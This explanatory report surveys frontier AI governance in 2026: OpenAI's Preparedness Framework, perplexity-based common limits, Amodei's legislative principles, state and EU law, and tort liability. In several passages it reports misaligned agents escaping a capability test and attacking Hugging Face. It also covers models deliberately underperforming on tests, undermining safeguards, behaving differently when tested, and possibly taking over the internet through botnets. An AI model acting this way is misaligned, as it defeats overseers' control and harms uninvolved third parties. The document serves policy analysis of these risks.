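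At the High level, the only safeguard OpenAI lists for self-improvement is stronger security against theft of model weights. At the Critical level, it must halt development until it has specified what safeguards and security would suffice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 text, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The promise to halt is the strictest in the document, but it leaves OpenAI to write the conditions for restarting after it has stopped.

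In this version, loss of control has no threshold of its own. OpenAI put the abilities most relevant to it into a separate group for further research. For two of these, acting for long periods without human direction and undermining safeguards, the listed responses apply only once a model is High or Critical in one of the three tracked areas. OpenAI would then report on its safeguards against misalignment and make sure they still work if the model tries to undermine them. If a model deliberately underperforms on tests, the listed response is to correct for this when measuring its abilities. If a model can survive and replicate without help, the response is to make that ability a tracked area. A model that was good at evading its overseers would trigger few safeguards for that reason alone. In practice, such a model would probably also be good at hacking, and a High rating in cybersecurity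 does require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. The July failure, however, happened during a capability test, and OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its main training runs.

The company makes the decisions and does not need outside approval. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides. A board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI may also lower its requirements without outside approval if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

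It is also uncertain who does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

OpenAI put the Critical rule into practice with Astra. In August it had only preliminary evidence that the model might meet the cybersecurity threshold, but it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold and applied its strictest security to all work on Astra. It continued some training and testing of Astra that met the new requirements. A defender can say the framework worked as intended, since the company slowed down and began to write the missing standard before it was sure it needed one. A critic can answer that OpenAI itself decided how much slowing down was enough.

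OpenAI itself concluded that the document was no longer adequate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which groups safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. This at least gives the research stage, where the July agents escaped, its own safeguards.

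### From separate policies to a common limit

A framework binds only the company that wrote it, so if a developer stops at its own threshold, its rivals may continue. For this reason, some people inside the companies have asked for limits that all of them share. In July 2026, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the letter as one of the earlier calls that OpenAI's later proposals build on.

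On 6 September, three days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. The same month, OpenAI promised to work with other developers, "with or without government support", on voluntary standards, including standards for when to slow down or stop. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as opposing a fully autonomous version "unless and until it can be done safely".

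On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of a milestone, a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought. Developers would then set further limits, each with its own conditions.

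He thinks this is urgent because AI may soon speed up the research that produces better models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he thinks many fundamental advances in training could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable as models get better at noticing when someone is testing or training them. He thinks AI will help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

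On 30 November, OpenAI published an essay in which Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, turned this into two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability, may outstrip people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each agreed threshold. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the test to be monitorability, or how well people or other software can tell what a model is doing. They say models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

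The first principle is stricter than the company's own framework, which lets a developer with good enough safeguards continue development. Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding, so good alignment would not by itself justify building it. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

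They also give a practical reason for acting together. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other developers applied similar standards, and they say this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Greek technology outlet Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and that the company said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Two leading developers have been willing to slow down without an agreement, but neither delay lasted long enough to show what they would do if slowing down meant falling behind their competitors.

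### What perplexity measures

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens, where p is the probability given to each actual token, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

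Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and then reversing the logarithm gives their geometric mean, and perplexity is 1 divided by that mean. Suppose a passage has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. Their geometric mean is the square root of 0.5 × 0.125, or 0.25, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. If the geometric mean rises to 0.5, perplexity falls to 2. A model that gave every token in the passage a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

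OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, measured on internal code that it kept out of training. Microsoft has since reported a score for its MAI-2 Base model on the same data, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The other columns below convert the published scores, assuming they use natural logarithms, as is usual.

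| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the actual token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

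Pachocki links these seemingly small differences to large changes in what models can do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when a model scoring about 0.76 started to produce important results. Pachocki admits nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it.

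This uncertainty is the best reason for a limit based on perplexity. A limit on general ability would apply even to capabilities that nobody had foreseen, whereas a threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons protects people only from dangers that someone has thought of. Limits on computing power are also general, but better methods let developers train stronger models with the same amount. thezvi quotes a METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking in a personal capacity, making this point in favour of perplexity while doubting that it was exactly the right measure.

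### Objections to the proposal

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* describes. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare. They also split text into tokens differently, and Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary alone can lower perplexity.

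Suppose one model divides a 12-byte passage into three tokens and gives each a probability of 0.25, while another divides it into six tokens and gives each 0.5. The first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2, even though both gave the whole passage the same probability (0.25³ = 0.5⁶ = 1/64). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests counting bits per byte instead. Both models here need 6 bits for the 12 bytes, so both correctly score 0.5. Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's directly only because the two models divide text the same way and Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data. With bits per byte, developers would no longer need to divide text the same way, but they would still need common test data.

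A more serious problem is that perplexity leaves out much of what makes current models capable. The score describes the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning also makes a model far more capable without changing its score. thezvi finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's figures, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far stronger. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A developer that reached the limit could keep improving its model by other means, which is presumably why Pachocki, Altman and Brockman want to use the score alongside other tests.

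Good average prediction also doesn't guarantee correct answers, as Google DeepMind researchers point out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.6 ten times in a row would choose correctly every time and have a perplexity of 1.67. Another model might give the right token 0.9 nine times, but only 0.1 the tenth time and strongly prefer a wrong one. Its perplexity would be lower, at about 1.38, despite a mistake that could break a computer program.

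Nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach, because some of what people write is unpredictable, so it is hard to decide how far apart successive limits should be. If the minimum were 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only about 17%. Pachocki expects gains near the minimum to look smaller on the scale but correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so equal steps between limits could permit ever larger increases in capability.

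Infocom reports that OpenAI's scores come from its internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. Publishing the test data would let anyone repeat the measurement, but it would also let a developer train on the data and spoil the comparison. An independent body could hold secret data and test every company's models, though the companies would have to give it access to their unreleased base models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but mentions that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data, and that the older scores may not account for a change in how OpenAI divides text.

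OpenAI's disclosure prompted Microsoft to publish its own score, as the argument for a race to the top would predict. Other companies may find it harder to follow. thezvi calls on Anthropic to publish its scores but notes that the company, which recently listed its shares, is in a legally restricted "quiet period" until 14 December. Securities law could expose it to claims over any figure it released. Publishing a score also commits a company to much less than accepting a limit does. Suleyman supported OpenAI's transparency and called for better coordination, but the statement accompanying Microsoft's score contained no promise to stop at any particular level.

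Constantin observes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it or what would happen to a developer that did not. The companies would have a strong interest in where the limit is set. A limit of 0.70, for instance, would stop OpenAI well before Microsoft, which could use the time to catch up. With a lower limit, OpenAI could extend its lead before it had to stop. OpenAI also currently knows more than anyone else about what its models can do at each level. A voluntary agreement would hold only while every participant believed that the others were keeping to it. Altman has suggested that the companies discuss perplexity under the White House Accords, in which, he says, they agreed to develop safety standards. Amodei had published proposals for legislation hours before Altman and Brockman's essay appeared.

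## The view that governments should set the limits and enforce them

People who want governments to set and enforce the limits worry about who would suffer if a company broke a voluntary agreement. OpenAI's customers accept its terms and can leave, but Hugging Face had no part in the test that led agents to attack it, and no chance to refuse. A more capable system could harm far more people who never agreed to the risk. Writing in September, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as July's could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

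The companies gain by going ahead. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether such an industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. Amodei partly agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Evidence about a new model's dangers is often ambiguous, and even an honest company may be too ready to read it favourably when billions of dollars are at stake.

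Careful companies also cannot protect the public from a careless one. Suppose that four companies each run a 0.1% risk of causing a disaster in a given year, that a fifth runs a 5% risk, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.999⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 5.4%

If the four careful companies halve their risk, the total falls only to 5.2%, but if the fifth company becomes as careful as the others, the total falls to 0.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a standard that only willing companies adopt may achieve little.

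Only a government can impose a standard on a company that does not want it. Companies that want a standard may also need government help, because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei notes in his September essay that some forms of coordination between developers are legally difficult without government support. Supporters therefore conclude that a public body should set the standard and have the power to stop a model that fails it.

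This argument gives good reasons to deny companies the final say, but it does not show that an agency would decide well. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, accepts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that an agency would have to make contested judgement calls because the science of measuring these risks is immature. He sees many problems with giving a government this power, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

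### Amodei's five principles

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about such behaviour from them. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic governments and industry coordinate the pace of development, and that the United States seek agreement with China.

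*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turns this into an early outline for legislation, with five principles. The rules would apply only to frontier companies. Amodei still considers a full halt infeasible and undesirable.

He would require a company to assess risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. The assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security. This rule would have applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the July activity. Zvi supports the requirement but suspects that a reluctant company could game any report the law specified. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law while keeping a separate policy.

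Government agencies or organisations they license would also test frontier models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its training, release or use inside the company, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and check that its safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes.

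The most novel proposal would make a company that has trained a model with significantly greater capabilities wait before using it to improve future frontier models. Amodei sees the use of AI to build AI as a spectrum, from routine work such as writing code to filter training data, to what he calls full recursive self-improvement, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks full recursive self-improvement may be possible in the near future, and the wait is meant to prevent it. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially. Safety work would be exempt, so people could study the new model in the meantime. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily.

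Research would continue during the wait, using the best model already in service. If researchers make one unit of progress a month with the old model and 1.5 with the new one, a two-month wait would leave them with two units instead of three. They would later need about 20 days with the new model to make up the difference. Each later model would bring another wait, so the delays would accumulate.

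Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his figures are. All of these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting adds about 2.6 days of delay when the wait is 14 days, but only 2.1 when it is 60. Even if the 60-day rate held for longer waits, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

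Lifland's estimate also generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, but Amodei's rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might avoid the rule by improving a model in many small steps, unless the agency counted those steps together.

Amodei's final principle would let an agency block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei's essay proposes no values for them. This would turn the conditional promises in developers' own frameworks into law, and developers would no longer write the conditions or decide whether they had met them.

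Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. An agency could measure computing power more easily than it could judge whether safeguards match a model's abilities, though more efficient methods would weaken the cap over time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a third design, in which licensed assessors would hold companies to a maximum level of risk. The group considers this the best system in principle but slow to prepare and hard to run competently. Its example limit is a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, which would add up to about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹²) if a company used the full allowance every month.

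### How far the November plan goes beyond June's

In June 2026, Amodei had asked for less in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Qualified outsiders would test models above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block the deployment of any model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

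Anthropic published a detailed framework with the essay. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would publish a safety framework and, at least once every six months, a report on risks. It would also have 15 days to tell the agency about any serious security incident. The government would review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capabilities, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time.

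In his June essay, Amodei focused on the point of release. By November, he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well. He also proposed directly slowing automated research, which he had listed in June among the risks to test for. In June he had warned that stricter rules might be necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but advised against imposing them before they were needed. His reasons for going further within months were those he gave in September.

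### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must show that they comply, either by signing and following the EU's voluntary code of practice or by some other means. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

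California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still writes them and may change them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. As amended, New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois added SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei groups all three as transparency legislation, meaning laws that require developers to disclose safety procedures, tests and serious incidents.

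| Law or proposal | Who is covered | Before training or internal use | Before release | Penalty or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold; a safety framework under the code | Testing and reduction of risks; a report on the model under the code | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal of a model from the EU market |
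| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | A published framework that covers internal use; regular summaries to a state office of risks from internal use | A published report on the model and its assessed risks | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | A published framework | A published report, as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
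| Anthropic's June framework | Developers above 10²⁵ operations with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | A published safety framework | Outside testing for four risks | Power to block or withdraw a model |
| Amodei's November principles | Frontier companies | Risk assessment; a 60- to 90-day wait before a much more capable model helps build its successors | Testing by an agency or licensed body | Power to block training, internal use or release |

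Neither California nor New York requires developers to get a licence before training or releasing a model, and neither state's law lets an agency block one. Their fines are also small for this industry. A $1 million penalty compares with the roughly $80 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. The EU's fines are much larger, and the European Commission can order a model off the European market, but it is less clear how far the EU's AI Act applies to models that a company only uses internally.

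The Hugging Face incident shows how narrow the reporting rules can be. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July incident killed or injured nobody. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that this second rule applied, because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability rather than provoke deception. Another could answer that the agents evaded technical limits without deceiving the company in the sense the law requires, or that the risk of catastrophe had not risen enough.

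In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California applies SB 53 will affect the rest of the United States and other countries.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The main national arrangement in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce these commitments, so a company that breaks them risks only its reputation and the government's displeasure, whereas in California it risks at least a fine for breaking its published framework.

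Amodei welcomes the Accord, which also encourages embedded evaluators. But he argues that one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The states have acted before Congress. In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. By September, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) had surveyed state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans for independent assessment of AI. Other members of Congress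 want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

Much of the dispute is over whether a federal law should override state laws (preemption). A single national rule would spare developers from following different state rules, and a frontier model rarely serves only one state. However, a weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave less regulation than there is now. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei would also keep developers' existing liability for harm, even when they comply with the new rules. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, as calls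 for restrictions grow.

### Comparisons with aviation, medicines and banking

Supporters of binding rules say that other dangerous industries already follow them. Neither passengers nor people on the ground can judge whether an aircraft is safe, so the FAA checks the design and can ground the fleet. The public cannot inspect a frontier model either. The FAA also controls test flights, because an experimental aircraft can crash before it goes on sale. The test-flight rules are the part of aviation law closest to Amodei's November plan, and the July incident is a good argument for copying them.

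Aviation regulators can specify what a wing must withstand because engineers know how metal fatigues and can learn from decades of accident reports. Nobody can yet specify a comparable test for loss of control of AI, which weakens the comparison with aviation. Aviation also shows how a regulator can come to depend on the companies it oversees. The FAA had delegated much of its safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Any plan that relies on licensed private testers would need to guard against the same dependence.

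Medicines offer a precedent for placing the burden of proof on the company. A drug developer generally needs permission before it first tests a medicine on people, and it must begin with small trials. Limited internal use of a new AI model is similar to such a trial. But a drug mainly endangers the people who take it, and it cannot behave differently because it is being tested, as a model might. Drug approval is also slow. Amodei writes in the same June essay that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, and he complains that such systems are too slow for the treatments AI may produce. An AI approval process that took even a tenth as long would outlast the lead that one frontier company usually has over another.

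Bank supervision avoids some of these problems because it follows the company rather than a single product. Amodei cites it as the precedent for embedded evaluators, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a broader case for regulating large developers as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, so a rule that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them may go out of date quickly. American law already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products also change fast.

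Banking also resembles AI in that one company's failure can harm people who never dealt with it. But a supervisor can compare a bank's capital with its possible losses in dollars, and the risk of losing control of a model has no such common unit. Access alone is also not enough. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them in time. An embedded evaluator who found a problem at an AI company would likewise need someone with the power to act on it.

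### Whether the rules would come too early

Even Karnofsky, who wants companies to adopt imperfect rules early, warns that premature regulation could be badly designed and hold back progress. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei also argued against detailed rules. He feared that a law written then would burden companies with pointless paperwork and miss the main dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws, which would supply evidence for better rules later.

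He now thinks the evidence exists. In June he pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he considered a risk to banks, infrastructure and national security. The July incident then provided an example of misaligned behaviour outside a laboratory. Regulators can now study real failures, which answers part of the objection, but these failures do not show which safeguards would be enough for a more capable model.

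One response is for the legislature to set general duties and let an agency revise the details, much as Karnofsky wants policymakers to allow for constant revision of safety practices. Amodei's outline does this by leaving the thresholds and the length of the wait to an agency. Companies could then face rules that change with little warning, but a statute with fixed numbers would have quickly become outdated, given how much Amodei's own proposals changed between June and November. The case for acting early is strongest for the measures that are easiest to reverse. If a 60-day wait proves pointless, an agency can shorten it, and research will have been slower for a few months.

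### Who would gain from regulation

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. UA.News reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made this accusation in 2025. In October 2026, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, giving critics more to cite. One of the company's leading lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

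Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks that regulating companies that can afford many lawyers would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, also reports Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could switch it off.

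The June framework partly answers this objection because its revenue and research spending thresholds exempt small companies. A fast-growing challenger would still have to pay for testing and audits just as it caught up. The waiting period, however, might help challengers. Anthropic's voluntary wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and if Congress wrote the law the same way, it would delay the leading company while others remained free to catch up. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News also cites, argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and much of the public distrusts the industry.

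Le Pogam is not quite fair about officials. In June, Amodei wanted to limit the power to block models to four risks and to protect companies against political favouritism, and in November he asked for a defined process. It is unclear whether such protections would work under pressure. Public bodies can also make mistakes, as AISI did in July when it gave its test agents access to the live internet. Karpf draws a different lesson from the conflict of interest, that Amodei's warnings are a reason to stop entrusting him with so much power. If critics are right that the companies are shaping the rules, Congress can write stricter ones without them, whereas doing nothing would leave the same companies in charge.

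### Competition with China

Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei called for in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins". If American companies have to wait while Chinese ones do not, a Chinese developer that no American agency can inspect might build the first system that nobody can control.

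Amodei replies that the United States can slow China down as well. InfoCom reports that he wants to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, and to end remote access to data centres from China. He also wants better protection for model weights and research secrets, and stricter measures against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Zvi lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

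How much time this would allow depends on the size of the lead. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as saying the best American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 60-day wait would cause an estimated four-month delay, which would fit within that lead. The extra year or two he wanted in September would be too long unless export controls widened the lead or China slowed down too.

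Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The first Chinese response was not encouraging, as Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Since then, the US government has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this, but a hotline would not limit what either country builds.

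## The view that developers should pay for the harm they cause

Liability, a legal duty to compensate people for harm, postpones the decision about which safeguards are good enough until harm has occurred. A company that writes its own safety framework or an agency that sets limits by law has to make that decision in advance. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its models cause has a financial reason to find the cheapest ways to prevent it, including ways that no official has thought of.

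Suppose a developer's agents have a 2% chance each year of doing $500 million of damage to other companies. If it had to pay for that damage, the developer would pay $10 million a year on average. A sandbox that halved the risk would save it $5 million a year. If the sandbox cost $3 million a year, the developer would buy it without being told to. If it cost $8 million, the developer would refuse, and the public would lose nothing, because the sandbox would cost more than the damage it prevented. A court would only have to establish afterwards who caused the damage and how much it cost.

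In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell analyzed when liability works better than regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about a risk and how to reduce it. It also costs less to run, because courts deal only with cases in which someone claims harm, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or might escape a lawsuit because nobody could trace the harm to it. Shavell concluded that neither is always better and that a full solution would use both.

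Frontier AI fits both halves of his analysis. Developers know far more about their models than any official does, but the worst harm could exceed what any company owns. Harm can also be hard to trace. When Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, it did not know whose agents were responsible. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue.

Some legal scholars therefore see liability as a way to fill gaps until legislators create proper regulation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, disagrees with three of them. He thinks liability should be the main instrument because it directly addresses the central problem, which is that companies training and deploying these systems put other people at risk.

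### Negligence and strict liability

American tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as accidental injury, usually requires the injured party to prove negligence. Courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, a test from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Someone suing OpenAI for negligence over the July break-in could cite the alert of 27 June, since stopping one test run would have cost the company little.

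Weil finds two main gaps in current American law in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his work. Victims must prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. The first gap is serious because nobody knows how to align a very capable model reliably. A developer might do everything experts consider reasonable and still lose control of its system, and the victims could not name a precaution it had failed to take. Weil is highly confident in this account of the law but acknowledges that his remedies are much more controversial.

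One remedy is strict liability. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Someone hit by rubble from a neighbour's blasting, or bitten by a neighbour's tiger, can claim compensation whatever precautions the neighbour took. To count as abnormally dangerous, an activity must be uncommon and must put others at great risk even when people do it carefully. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but a huge number of people use them, so whether AI qualifies may depend on which of these activities a court considers.

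The two rules lead to different decisions when a risk remains after every reasonable precaution. Suppose a planned training run would earn the developer $30 million but still has a 0.1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, an expected loss of $50 million. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if harm occurs, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $20 million overall, so it has a reason to wait or to look for a safeguard that no court would have required.

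Strict liability could also prevent work that benefits the public. If a model helps a laboratory find a new drug, the patients gain much more than the developer. A company that pays for all the harm its models cause but receives only part of the benefit may develop too little. Supporters can answer that a government could subsidise useful research directly instead of leaving accident victims to bear the cost. That answer works better for medical research, which governments already fund, than for the general benefits of a widely used model.

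Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Without such a law, a developer might try this defence under either rule to deny that it caused the harm. According to Athrappully (2026), the nonprofits that sued five developers in November rely on AB 316 to hold the companies responsible for what their systems do.

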